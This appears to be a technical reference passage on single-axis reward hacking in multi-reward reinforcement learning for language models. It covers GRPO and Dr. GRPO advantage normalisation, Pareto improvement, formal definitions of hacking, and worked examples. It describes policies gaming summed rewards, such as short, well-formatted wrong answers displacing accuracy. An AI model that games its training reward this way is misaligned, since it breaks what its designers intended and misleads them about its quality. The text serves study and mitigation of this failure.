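# Single-axis reward hacking in multi-objective reinforcement learning

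## How does training on several rewards at once work?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A scoring rule rewards the results of the system's actions, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward has several components. For a language model, these might be the correctness, brevity and readability of an answer. Developers commonly add the components into a single number and train on that. This total can rise while some of its components fall. Single-axis reward hacking is a harmful case of this, in which the model gains on one component, loses on the others, and becomes worse by the standard its designers care about.

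Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the *prompt* (the question or instruction) and the text so far, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. It stops when it emits an end marker or reaches its length limit. The finished text is a *sampled response*. Because the draws are random, sixteen attempts at one prompt usually give sixteen different texts, some better than others. The training method described below relies entirely on those differences.

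### Why several rewards, and why add them up

People usually want more from a model than correct answers. A program may have to parse the answer, so the format matters. Long answers cost money, and some answers are unsafe or hard to read. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety, coherence and gender bias among the preferences that developers try to train in. The individual rewards can be simple. In *GDPO*'s tool-calling task, one reward is 1 if the output has all the required fields in the right order and 0 if not, while a second scores the calls themselves from −3 to 3. In its maths task, one reward is for the right final answer and another is for staying within 4,000 tokens. The *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, has a recipe for reproducing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero that also pairs an accuracy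 reward with a format reward. For translation into Japanese, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) combined a translation quality score with a readability score.

Each component is an *axis*, and the list of a response's scores on all the axes is its *reward vector*. The usual next step is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_d r_d$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_d$ are the scores on $d$ axes, the weights $w$ express how much each axis matters, and $R$ is the *scalar reward*. This approach is practical because, according to *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fixing the weights reduces the problem to one with a single objective, which any standard method can solve. In the TRL library, a user passes a list of reward functions, and the software adds their outputs, applying weights if the user supplies them (Hugging Face, *GRPO Trainer*).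 Leaving the weights out still weights the axes implicitly, because their scores can have different ranges. For example, a correctness score that runs from −3 to 3 has six times the range of a format score that runs from 0 to 1.

Weighted sums of rewards were in use, and criticised, long before language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workflow as "a semi-blind manual process" in which an engineer guesses at rewards and penalties, trains, looks at the behaviour, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the result is acceptable. Because the engineer tries only a few weightings, that result may be far worse than the best available. The guide gives the example of controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both fast and smoothly. An early study got decent results with one scalar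 reward, but a later one found better controllers by trying several trade-offs between the two goals. Outcomes also don't scale neatly with the weights, so doubling the reward for power output will not generally double the power. A scalar value also makes it hard to explain a decision afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase, its value function can show that swerving would have scored 3.451 units lower, but not that swerving would have saved the vase while slightly raising the risk of hitting the dog.

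### What an update does

Training adjusts the policy's parameters so that the average reward goes up. The standard tool is the policy gradient, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derive for language models. For a prompt $q$ and a sampled response $o$, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\bigl(R(q,o) - b\bigr)$$

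The first factor is the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$ to make that exact response more probable. The bracket is the *advantage*, which is the response's reward minus a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the policy's expected reward on that prompt. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the further the advantage is from zero, the larger the update.

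Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant baseline still gives zero. To see how the noise arises, suppose every response to a prompt earns between 50 and 51 points. Without a baseline, the update would raise the probability of whatever response the model sampled, even the worst one, and the effect of the small differences in reward would show only over a great many samples.

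In the simplest setting, where the reward is given once at the end, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes the whole response more or less likely, including both its good and bad features.

### One step of GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

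A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each one, the current policy generates a group of $G$ responses; $G$ was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and is 16 in the R1-Zero recipe. The reward functions score every response, and with several axes the software forms the weighted sum at this point. The group-normalised advantage of response $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A response therefore competes only with its siblings. A reward of 2 gives a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

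Last comes the update itself. Its objective is to raise the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group:

$$\min\bigl[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\bigr]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens of response $i$, and the objective averages over them by dividing by the response's length, $|o_i|$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model sampled it, so it starts at 1. Clipping limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, once the probability of a token in a good response has risen by 20 per cent, raising it further adds nothing to the objective. For a token in a bad response, the same is true of lowering its probability by more than 20 per cent. Clipping only matters when the trainer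 makes several updates from the same samples. It had no effect in *DeepSeekMath*, which made only one, because the ratio was still 1.

The remaining term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The choice of $\beta$ varies a lot. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, the R1-Zero recipe uses 0.001, and the TRL default is zero, which Hugging Face describes as common practice. Liu and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty when a rule checks the final answer. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, they say, but such a rule does not become less accurate as the text changes. Their argument is fair for maths with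 a single checkable reward, but weaker when one of the axes is a learned score for style or translation quality, which is common in multi-reward training.

### Dr. GRPO, the version without the division

The same paper by Liu and colleagues argues that two of the divisions in GRPO do not belong there. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps only the subtraction:

$$A_i = R_i-\mu$$

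The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives prompts unequal weight. Suppose a prompt has sixteen responses, each with a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each right answer gets an advantage of 1. If only one is right, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the right answer gets an advantage of 3.87. Under Dr. GRPO, these advantages are 0.5 and 0.94. The division therefore gives extra weight to very hard prompts and, by symmetry, very easy ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) treats the choice of method as an adjustable setting: GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

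Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, $1/|o_i|$. This division spreads a response's penalty over its tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one, and the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. This matters for multi-reward training because brevity is often one of the rewards, and the optimiser may already be pushing on length before any length reward is added. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off, while Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. They removed both divisions together, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from removing the division by the standard deviation.

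### Four responses, worked through

Suppose the prompt asks for a translation in plain language, and two reward functions score each response from 0 to 2, one for accuracy and one for readability. Both rewards have a weight of 1. The policy samples four responses. A is accurate and reasonably clear. B is just as accurate but very hard to read. C is very easy to read but gets the meaning wrong. D is half right and hard to read.

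| Response | Accuracy | Readability | Total | GRPO advantage | Dr. GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −1 |

The mean total is 2. The squared differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the square root of that, 0.71, is the standard deviation. Dividing A's lead of 1 by 0.71 gives 1.41. (Some software divides the squares by three instead of four, one less than the group size, and would report 1.22.)

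The update makes A more likely and D less likely. It does not directly push B or C up or down, because they tie at zero even though only one of them is an accurate translation. The tie arises when the rewards are added, before any normalising. Methods such as MO-GRPO and GDPO instead normalise each axis before adding.

The weights determine which responses tie. If the weight on readability is halved, the totals become 2.5, 2, 1 and 1, and the GRPO advantages become 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The update now favours B and penalises C as much as D. Under GRPO, only the ratio between the weights matters. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the advantages unchanged because the standard deviation also grows tenfold, whereas under Dr. GRPO every advantage would grow tenfold. Hugging Face warns users that without scaling by the standard deviation, the size of the updates depends directly on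 the raw scale of the rewards.

### Pareto improvement

Policies are harder to compare when there are several rewards, but Pareto dominance offers one comparison that needs no weights. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), a paper on finding good trade-offs between objectives, gives the usual definition: one vector Pareto dominates another if it is at least as high on every component and the two are not equal. In the group above, A dominates B and D but not C, which scores higher on readability. A *Pareto improvement* is a change to a policy that raises at least one of its average rewards and lowers none, so the new vector of average rewards dominates the old one.

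The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. Along the front, gaining on one axis means losing on another, and weights are one way to pick a point on it. Whether weighted sums can reach every point depends on the policies. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that they can, which relies on the set of achievable average rewards being convex (having no dents). *Divide and Conquer* deals with deterministic policies, for which the set can have dents that make weighted sums miss part of the front. A language model that samples its tokens at random is closer to the convex case, at least in theory.

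With positive weights, every Pareto improvement raises the weighted sum, but not every increase in the sum is a Pareto improvement. The four responses average 1.25 for accuracy and 0.75 for readability, a total of 2. If further training raised accuracy to 1.5 and left readability at 0.75, the total would rise to 2.25 and the change would be a Pareto improvement. If it lowered accuracy to 0.9 and raised readability to 1.4, the total would rise to 2.3, but the change would not be a Pareto improvement because the translations would be less accurate.

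## When is a gain on one reward at the expense of others hacking, and when is it a fair trade?

In the translation example, one change lowered accuracy by 0.35 points and raised readability by 0.65, so the total rose under a training reward that weighted the two equally. The change makes the model worse only if the designers value a point of accuracy at more than about 1.86 points of readability (0.65 divided by 0.35). If they value it at 1 or 1.5 points, the trade was fair. If they are translating medicine labels and value it at 10, the change made the model worse even though the training reward rose.

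### Two rewards that rank policies differently

The reward that training optimises is the *proxy*, and the one the designers actually want is the *true reward*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

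$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), even though its true reward is lower (1 against 2). A proxy that rewards every room can also fail. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5).

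Leaving a room out of the proxy can look safe. If all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But this assumes the robot never chooses at random. Suppose it always cleans the bedroom and cleans the attic one time in ten. It then averages 1.1 on both the proxy and the true reward, whereas cleaning the bedroom and kitchen would earn 1 on the proxy and a true reward of 2.

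Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies has room for small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and when two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change always raises one and lowers the other. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. But a language model picks its tokens at random, which makes it closer to the first case than to the finite one. A weighted sum with slightly wrong weights is then hackable whenever the model can trade one axis against another.

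That makes the definition too broad to use as a diagnosis. It counts reversals that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition is more useful for judging a change that has already happened, as with the translations above.

### Hacking at the optimum of a combined reward

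Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, apply the same idea to the policy that training is aiming for. Let $J_f$ be the average of the combined reward. The combination exhibits *multi-reward hacking* if, for every policy $\pi_f$ that maximises $J_f$, there is another policy $\pi$ with

$$J_f(\pi_f) > J_f(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi_f) < J^*(\pi)$$

The fault lies in the combination, and each reward in it may be perfectly sensible.

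They illustrate this with a model of one prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, which can stand for correctness and brevity. The policy can guess briefly or attempt a proper solution. With their numbers, a guess is always brief and is correct 10 per cent of the time. An attempt is correct 91 per cent of the time and brief 10 per cent of the time. The plain sum of the two rewards averages 1.10 for guessing and 1.01 for attempting, so the optimal policy always guesses. Whether that is hacking depends on the true reward:

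| True reward | Guess | Attempt | Verdict on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.91 | Hacking |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.19 | 0.83 | Hacking |
| 0.52 correctness + 0.48 brevity | 0.53 | 0.52 | Fair trade |

The policy is the same in every row. In the last row the designers still value correctness more than brevity, but not by enough to justify the attempt.

In general, attempting a problem is better than giving a short guess when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. Here $w_P$ and $w_A$ are the true weights on correctness and brevity, and $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, excluding cases where one response would have earned both rewards anyway. In the table, $\rho$ is 0.9. On a very hard prompt it might be 0.05, and then guessing is better even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 (an expected reward of 0.19, against 0.14 for attempting). So whether a short wrong answer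 is hacking or a fair trade can depend on whether the model could have solved the problem.

Neither policy Pareto dominates the other, since the guessing policy scores higher on brevity and the attempting policy scores higher on correctness. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can be Pareto optimal on the measured rewards and still be hacking, because hacking is judged against a true reward that isn't available during training.

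Whether a trade counts as hacking also depends on the policy used for comparison. A 2024 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Under this definition, hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training. Comparing with a model trained only on the true reward is stricter and can give a different verdict. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on the sum of correctness and brevity. The trained model gave nine-token answers and solved 22 per cent of test problems within four tries, compared with 8 per cent for the untrained model and 63 per cent for one trained on correctness alone. If correctness is what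 the designers want, the run improved on its starting point but gave up most of the available gain. The stricter comparison seems right here, because training is meant to improve a model, not just to avoid making it worse.

### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

So far, every reward has been included in the sum. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when some are left out. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the reward covers only some of them. A shared constraint limits what is possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others, and lowering one leaves more. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser raises the reward as far as the constraint allows.

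If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the reward, and use the slack this creates to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The reward would then go up, so the process had not settled.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, since well-being is very hard to measure. If no value can go below zero, the best policy for that reward sets revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a true utility of 14.1. An even split of 5 each would give 20.

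An attribute can reach its floor without disaster if the floor is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to produce that situation, because the more revenue the system already has, the less another unit is worth compared with the well-being lost to gain it.

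It is less clear how far this applies to language models, so the theorem is best read as showing the direction of the pressure on unrewarded qualities. The argument assumes that every unrewarded quality competes with the rewarded ones for a limited resource. Response length is limited, so an unrewarded explanation may well disappear under a brevity reward, but correct grammar may survive because it need not compete with brevity. A model early in training may also be able to improve on everything at once, and real training stops long before the optimum. The meta-review that NeurIPS published for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists applicability to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns.

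### Unmeasured, outweighed or mismeasured

When an axis that people care about gets worse during training, there are three possible explanations: the reward doesn't measure it, gives it too little weight, or measures it wrongly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used a similar classification for nine faulty rewards in simulated environments. It calls wrong weights "misweighting" and using a different quantity to represent the same concept "ontological" misspecification. Its third type, "scope", covers measuring in too few places, as when a city monitors traffic speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine rewards led to hacking.

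A better way of combining rewards can most directly help an axis that is *outweighed*. For example, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths with equal weights on accuracy, format and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because short, well-formatted wrong answers took over. Accuracy lost 0.168 while the other two rewards gained 0.696 between them, so the change is a net loss only if accuracy counts for more than about four times as much as each of the others. Most people would surely give it that much weight in a maths model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in an agent trained on a sum of five rewards. Around step 1302, accuracy was falling while the scores for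 good behaviour still rose, because the agent earns each reward in the sum independently of the rest.

Yuan and colleagues then adjusted the weights during training, raising them for rewards that were lagging, unstable or stagnant. Across three maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 56 per cent accuracy before training, 38 per cent after training with fixed equal weights, and 61 per cent after training with adjusted weights. But the format score was 70 with adjusted weights, against 94 with fixed weights, and length control was lower by a similar amount. The unweighted average of the three scores was also lower (67 against 75). Adjusting the weights therefore traded format and length control for accuracy, which is an improvement only if accuracy matters most.

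Combining the measured rewards differently cannot restore an axis that is unmeasured. For example, if the reward omits well-being, changing the weights on revenue and engagement does nothing to protect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead propose preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes, or having people repeatedly revise which attributes the reward covers as the situation changes.

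A *mismeasured* axis is harder to classify. If a judge model gives high marks for a confident tone, its score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure falls, and giving that score more weight makes things worse. Combining the rewards better helps only if another reward registers the failure accurately. Li and colleagues tested a deliberately faulty reward that rewarded any negative final answer in maths, although only about 5 per cent of the correct answers were negative. Adding it to the correctness reward ruined the model, but giving it only when the answer was correct did no harm. That fix depends on a reliable check of correctness, which open-ended tasks often lack. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where a model grades responses against a list of criteria. It uses separate metrics for responses that exploit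 the grader and for criteria that the list fails to specify. The distinction is useful because the first problem calls for a better grader and the second for a better list.

### Where "single-axis" comes from

The phrase "single-axis reward hacking" comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026), a paper on training models for open-ended tasks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already warned that a learned reward may be vulnerable if it is pathologically high along even one dimension.

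Umer and colleagues' method compares responses along several axes using a learned preference model rather than hand-written rewards. When it used three axes, they roughly matched helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The formal result on "single-axis hacking" concerns a policy that beats a reference policy on one axis and does worse on all the others, but it does not involve a true reward. A model that became much safer and slightly less fluent would also fit that pattern, so calling it hacking requires the further condition that the true reward falls. The number of axes that improve is less important. In Yuan and colleagues' maths run, two rewards rose and one fell, and the harm was of the same kind.

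Umer and colleagues blame the single score, which they call an "incomplete proxy" in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. This stretches the term, because the theorem is about attributes missing from the reward, whereas a single score can include every attribute but weigh them badly. Umer and colleagues' method keeps the axes separate, which may help an axis that would otherwise be outweighed. But they acknowledge that it cannot recover a quality the preference model does not represent, and that normalising each axis will amplify any biases the model has.

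### Compression as a general cause

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one explanation for all of these failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of a response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a simple score, so very different responses can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same if they reach the same answer.

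According to the survey, two further forces turn this loss of information into hacking. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that score well and take little effort to produce, and repeated rounds of training let the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other until their shared blind spots become stable. The hacks range from padding an answer with surface features that score well, through faking reasoning and manipulating the judge, to tampering with the tests.

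The hypothesis covers all three explanations for a falling score on one axis, because compression can drop a quality, give it too little weight, or replace it with something that merely correlates with it. But it is so broad that it would be hard to refute, and compression alone does not determine whether a reward can be hacked. If the true reward is a weighted sum, a single number with the right weights keeps everything needed to rank policies. Keeping the scores separate, meanwhile, does not protect a quality that the designers forgot to score.

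## What can a group-normalised scalar reward not see?

GRPO adds up the weighted scores, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each step discards some information about the separate axes, even if the designers find the right weights, and fixing the problem in one step usually doesn't fix it in the others.

### The sum hides trades between axes

In the translation example, response B scored 2 for accuracy and 0 for readability, while C scored 0 and 2. Both total 2, so both get an advantage of zero. With $d$ axes, a change in the scores leaves the total alone whenever

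$$w_1\,\Delta r_1 + w_2\,\Delta r_2 + \dots + w_d\,\Delta r_d = 0$$

where $\Delta r_k$ is the change on axis $k$. One equation in $d$ unknowns leaves $d-1$ independent directions of change. With two equally weighted axes there is one such direction, which swaps accuracy for readability point for point. With three axes there are two, and with five there are four.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that normalising within the group does not recover any of this. They train models to caption images, with one reward for correct claims, one for covering what a reference caption mentions, and one for the quality of the writing. Their proof holds every response in the group fixed except one, whose total is $s_1$. The other totals are then constants, so the group's mean and standard deviation can change only through $s_1$:

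$$A_1 = \frac{s_1 - \mu(s_1)}{\sigma(s_1)}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the responses' total rewards, so any two reward vectors with the same total get the same advantage. Changing how one response's total is split between the axes also leaves the other responses' advantages unchanged. If C scored 1 on both axes, or 2 for accuracy and 0 for readability, no advantage in its group would change.

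Captioning scores vary continuously, so exact ties are less common than with yes-or-no rewards, but the advantage still doesn't change when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount. Ye and colleagues show this with two fixed responses that score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), and a third whose scores they vary. The third response's advantage is 1.37 whether it scores (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9).

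The second half of their proof shows that normalising each axis before adding generally breaks such ties. In the captioning example, the third response would get 0.34 in one case and 0.27 in the other. But B and C in the translation group would still tie at zero, because accuracy and readability happen to have the same spread there (0.83), and dividing both by the same number doesn't change their balance. Some combinations must also tie because the result is still one number computed from several scores. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a related objection, that normalising and then adding still weights the rewards implicitly.

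*LightningRL* (2026), which trains models for accuracy and speed, measures how common ties are. Its "Collapse Ratio" is the share of response pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. Normalising each reward separately lowers the ratio substantially. A lower ratio means that the update distinguishes between more pairs of responses, but these may not be the distinctions the designers care about.

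### The division removes the size of the differences

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues consider the smallest case, with two yes-or-no rewards and two responses. Each response's rewards sum to 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO's normalisation reduces these six to two pairs of advantages. The totals (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) give both responses an advantage of zero, while (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) all give −0.7071 and 0.7071.

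These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by one less than the group size. For (0,1), the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.7071, so the better response gets an advantage of 0.5/0.7071 = 0.7071. The population formula used elsewhere in this reference gives −1 and 1. The choice of formula rescales every advantage in the group equally, so the number of outcomes stays at two. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, when there are only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

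Liu and colleagues argue that (0,2) should produce a stronger signal than (0,1), because the better response in (0,2) satisfies both rewards instead of one. That is reasonable if the size of a reward is supposed to matter. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation restores the distinction, giving advantages of ±1 for (0,2) and ±0.5 for (0,1).

The enumeration starts from totals, by which point the sum has already merged some cases. Extending it to individual scores and slightly larger groups separates the effects of the two operations:

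| | 2 responses | 3 responses | 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of individual scores | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Combinations of totals | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Distinct sets of advantages, GRPO | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Same, without the division | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Same, each reward normalised separately | 3 | 6 | 14 |

With sixteen responses, there are 153 combinations of totals, which GRPO reduces to 121 distinct sets of advantages. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would produce 136. Liu and colleagues likewise find that, as groups grow, removing this division adds only a few distinct sets, while normalising each reward separately adds many more.

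However, one example that Liu and colleagues use to argue for separate normalisation does not work. Two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so each response totals 1. Liu and colleagues say their method gives non-zero advantages here. Normalising the first reward gives 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, but normalising the second gives −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so with equal weights the two cancel. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in a group, because one reward is then a constant minus the other.

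Counting distinct sets also understates what the division removes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ViRA* that GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount. Totals of 3, 2, 2 and 1 therefore give the same advantages as 2.03, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.01. The relative gaps within a group survive, but the advantages don't reflect whether the differences are large or trivial.

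One very large difference causes the opposite problem. Suppose response D in the translation group receives a penalty of 100 for running too long, which takes its total from 1 to −99. The standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 43.9. A's advantage is now 0.59 and B's is 0.57, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.41 to 0.02, although neither response has changed. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that as one reward in a group becomes more extreme, the differences among the other responses' advantages tend to zero. An axis with occasional huge penalties can therefore erase the signal from the other axes.

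### Tiny differences become full-sized advantages

When a group's totals are almost equal, GRPO divides by a number close to zero. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, describe how this turns a slight preference for short answers into a strong one. Some trainers encourage brevity by multiplying the reward $r$ by a discount for each token of reasoning:

$$R = \gamma^{L} r$$

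Here $L$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99999 and four responses to an easy problem are all correct, with lengths of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. Without the discount, every reward would be 1 and every advantage zero. The discount changes the rewards to 0.9900, 0.9891, 0.9881 and 0.9871, and the advantages to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

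In a group with two right answers, two wrong ones and no discount, the advantages are 1 and −1. That gap of 2 is smaller than the gap of 2.68 between the shortest and longest answers in the all-correct group. Kassenaar and colleagues warn that the model then learns to shorten its answers instead of solving harder problems. They still subtract the group mean but no longer divide by the standard deviation. In this example, that would leave a gap of 0.003 between the shortest and longest correct answers, compared with 1 between right and wrong answers.

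The effect is strongest when a single response differs from the rest. Lin and colleagues show that if all $N$ responses are correct and one incurs an extra cost, however small, its advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$. In a group of twelve that is −3.32, the largest magnitude an advantage can have in a group of that size.

Software usually adds a small constant, commonly 0.0001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this helps only when the standard deviation is very small. In the length example it is 0.0011, so the constant would reduce the advantages by only 8 per cent.

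Yes-or-no rewards are much safer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that in any group of eight with a mixture of 0s and 1s, the sample standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. They train models to recommend films and other items using replies to requests on Reddit, and one of their rewards is a fraction, the share of people who suggested a title. If one of eight lists names a film that one person out of 40 suggested, and the others score nothing at that position, the list's advantage there is 2.47, the same as if all 40 had suggested the film.

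When Li and colleagues trained with that reward, one run diverged, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally with the same reward once they controlled the length of the lists, and dividing by the group's standard deviation helped. They therefore treat the extreme amplification as a worst case. It still matters for multi-reward training, because adding a finely graded score for brevity or style to a yes-or-no correctness reward makes the total finely graded too.

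Amplification does the most harm when the small differences are noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus random error. If the responses are about equally good, most of the spread in rewards is error, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up until it looks like a real difference in quality. In its experiments, removing the division improved performance when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error in the update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it, other things being equal.

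A trade between axes can itself create these conditions. For two equally weighted rewards,

$$\text{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \text{Var}(r_1) + \text{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

If responses that do well on one axis do badly on the other, the covariance is negative and the total varies less than its parts. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) names this as a cause of instability, since it can push the shared denominator towards zero. Here is an example with scores from 0 to 1:

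| Response | Accuracy | Readability | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.58 |

Accuracy ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 but barely affects the result. The first response gets the largest advantage possible in a group of four because its total is 0.01 higher than the others, a difference that a readability scorer could easily produce by chance. If the scorer had given the fourth response an extra 0.02, that response would have had the highest advantage.

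### The mean absorbs a uniform decline

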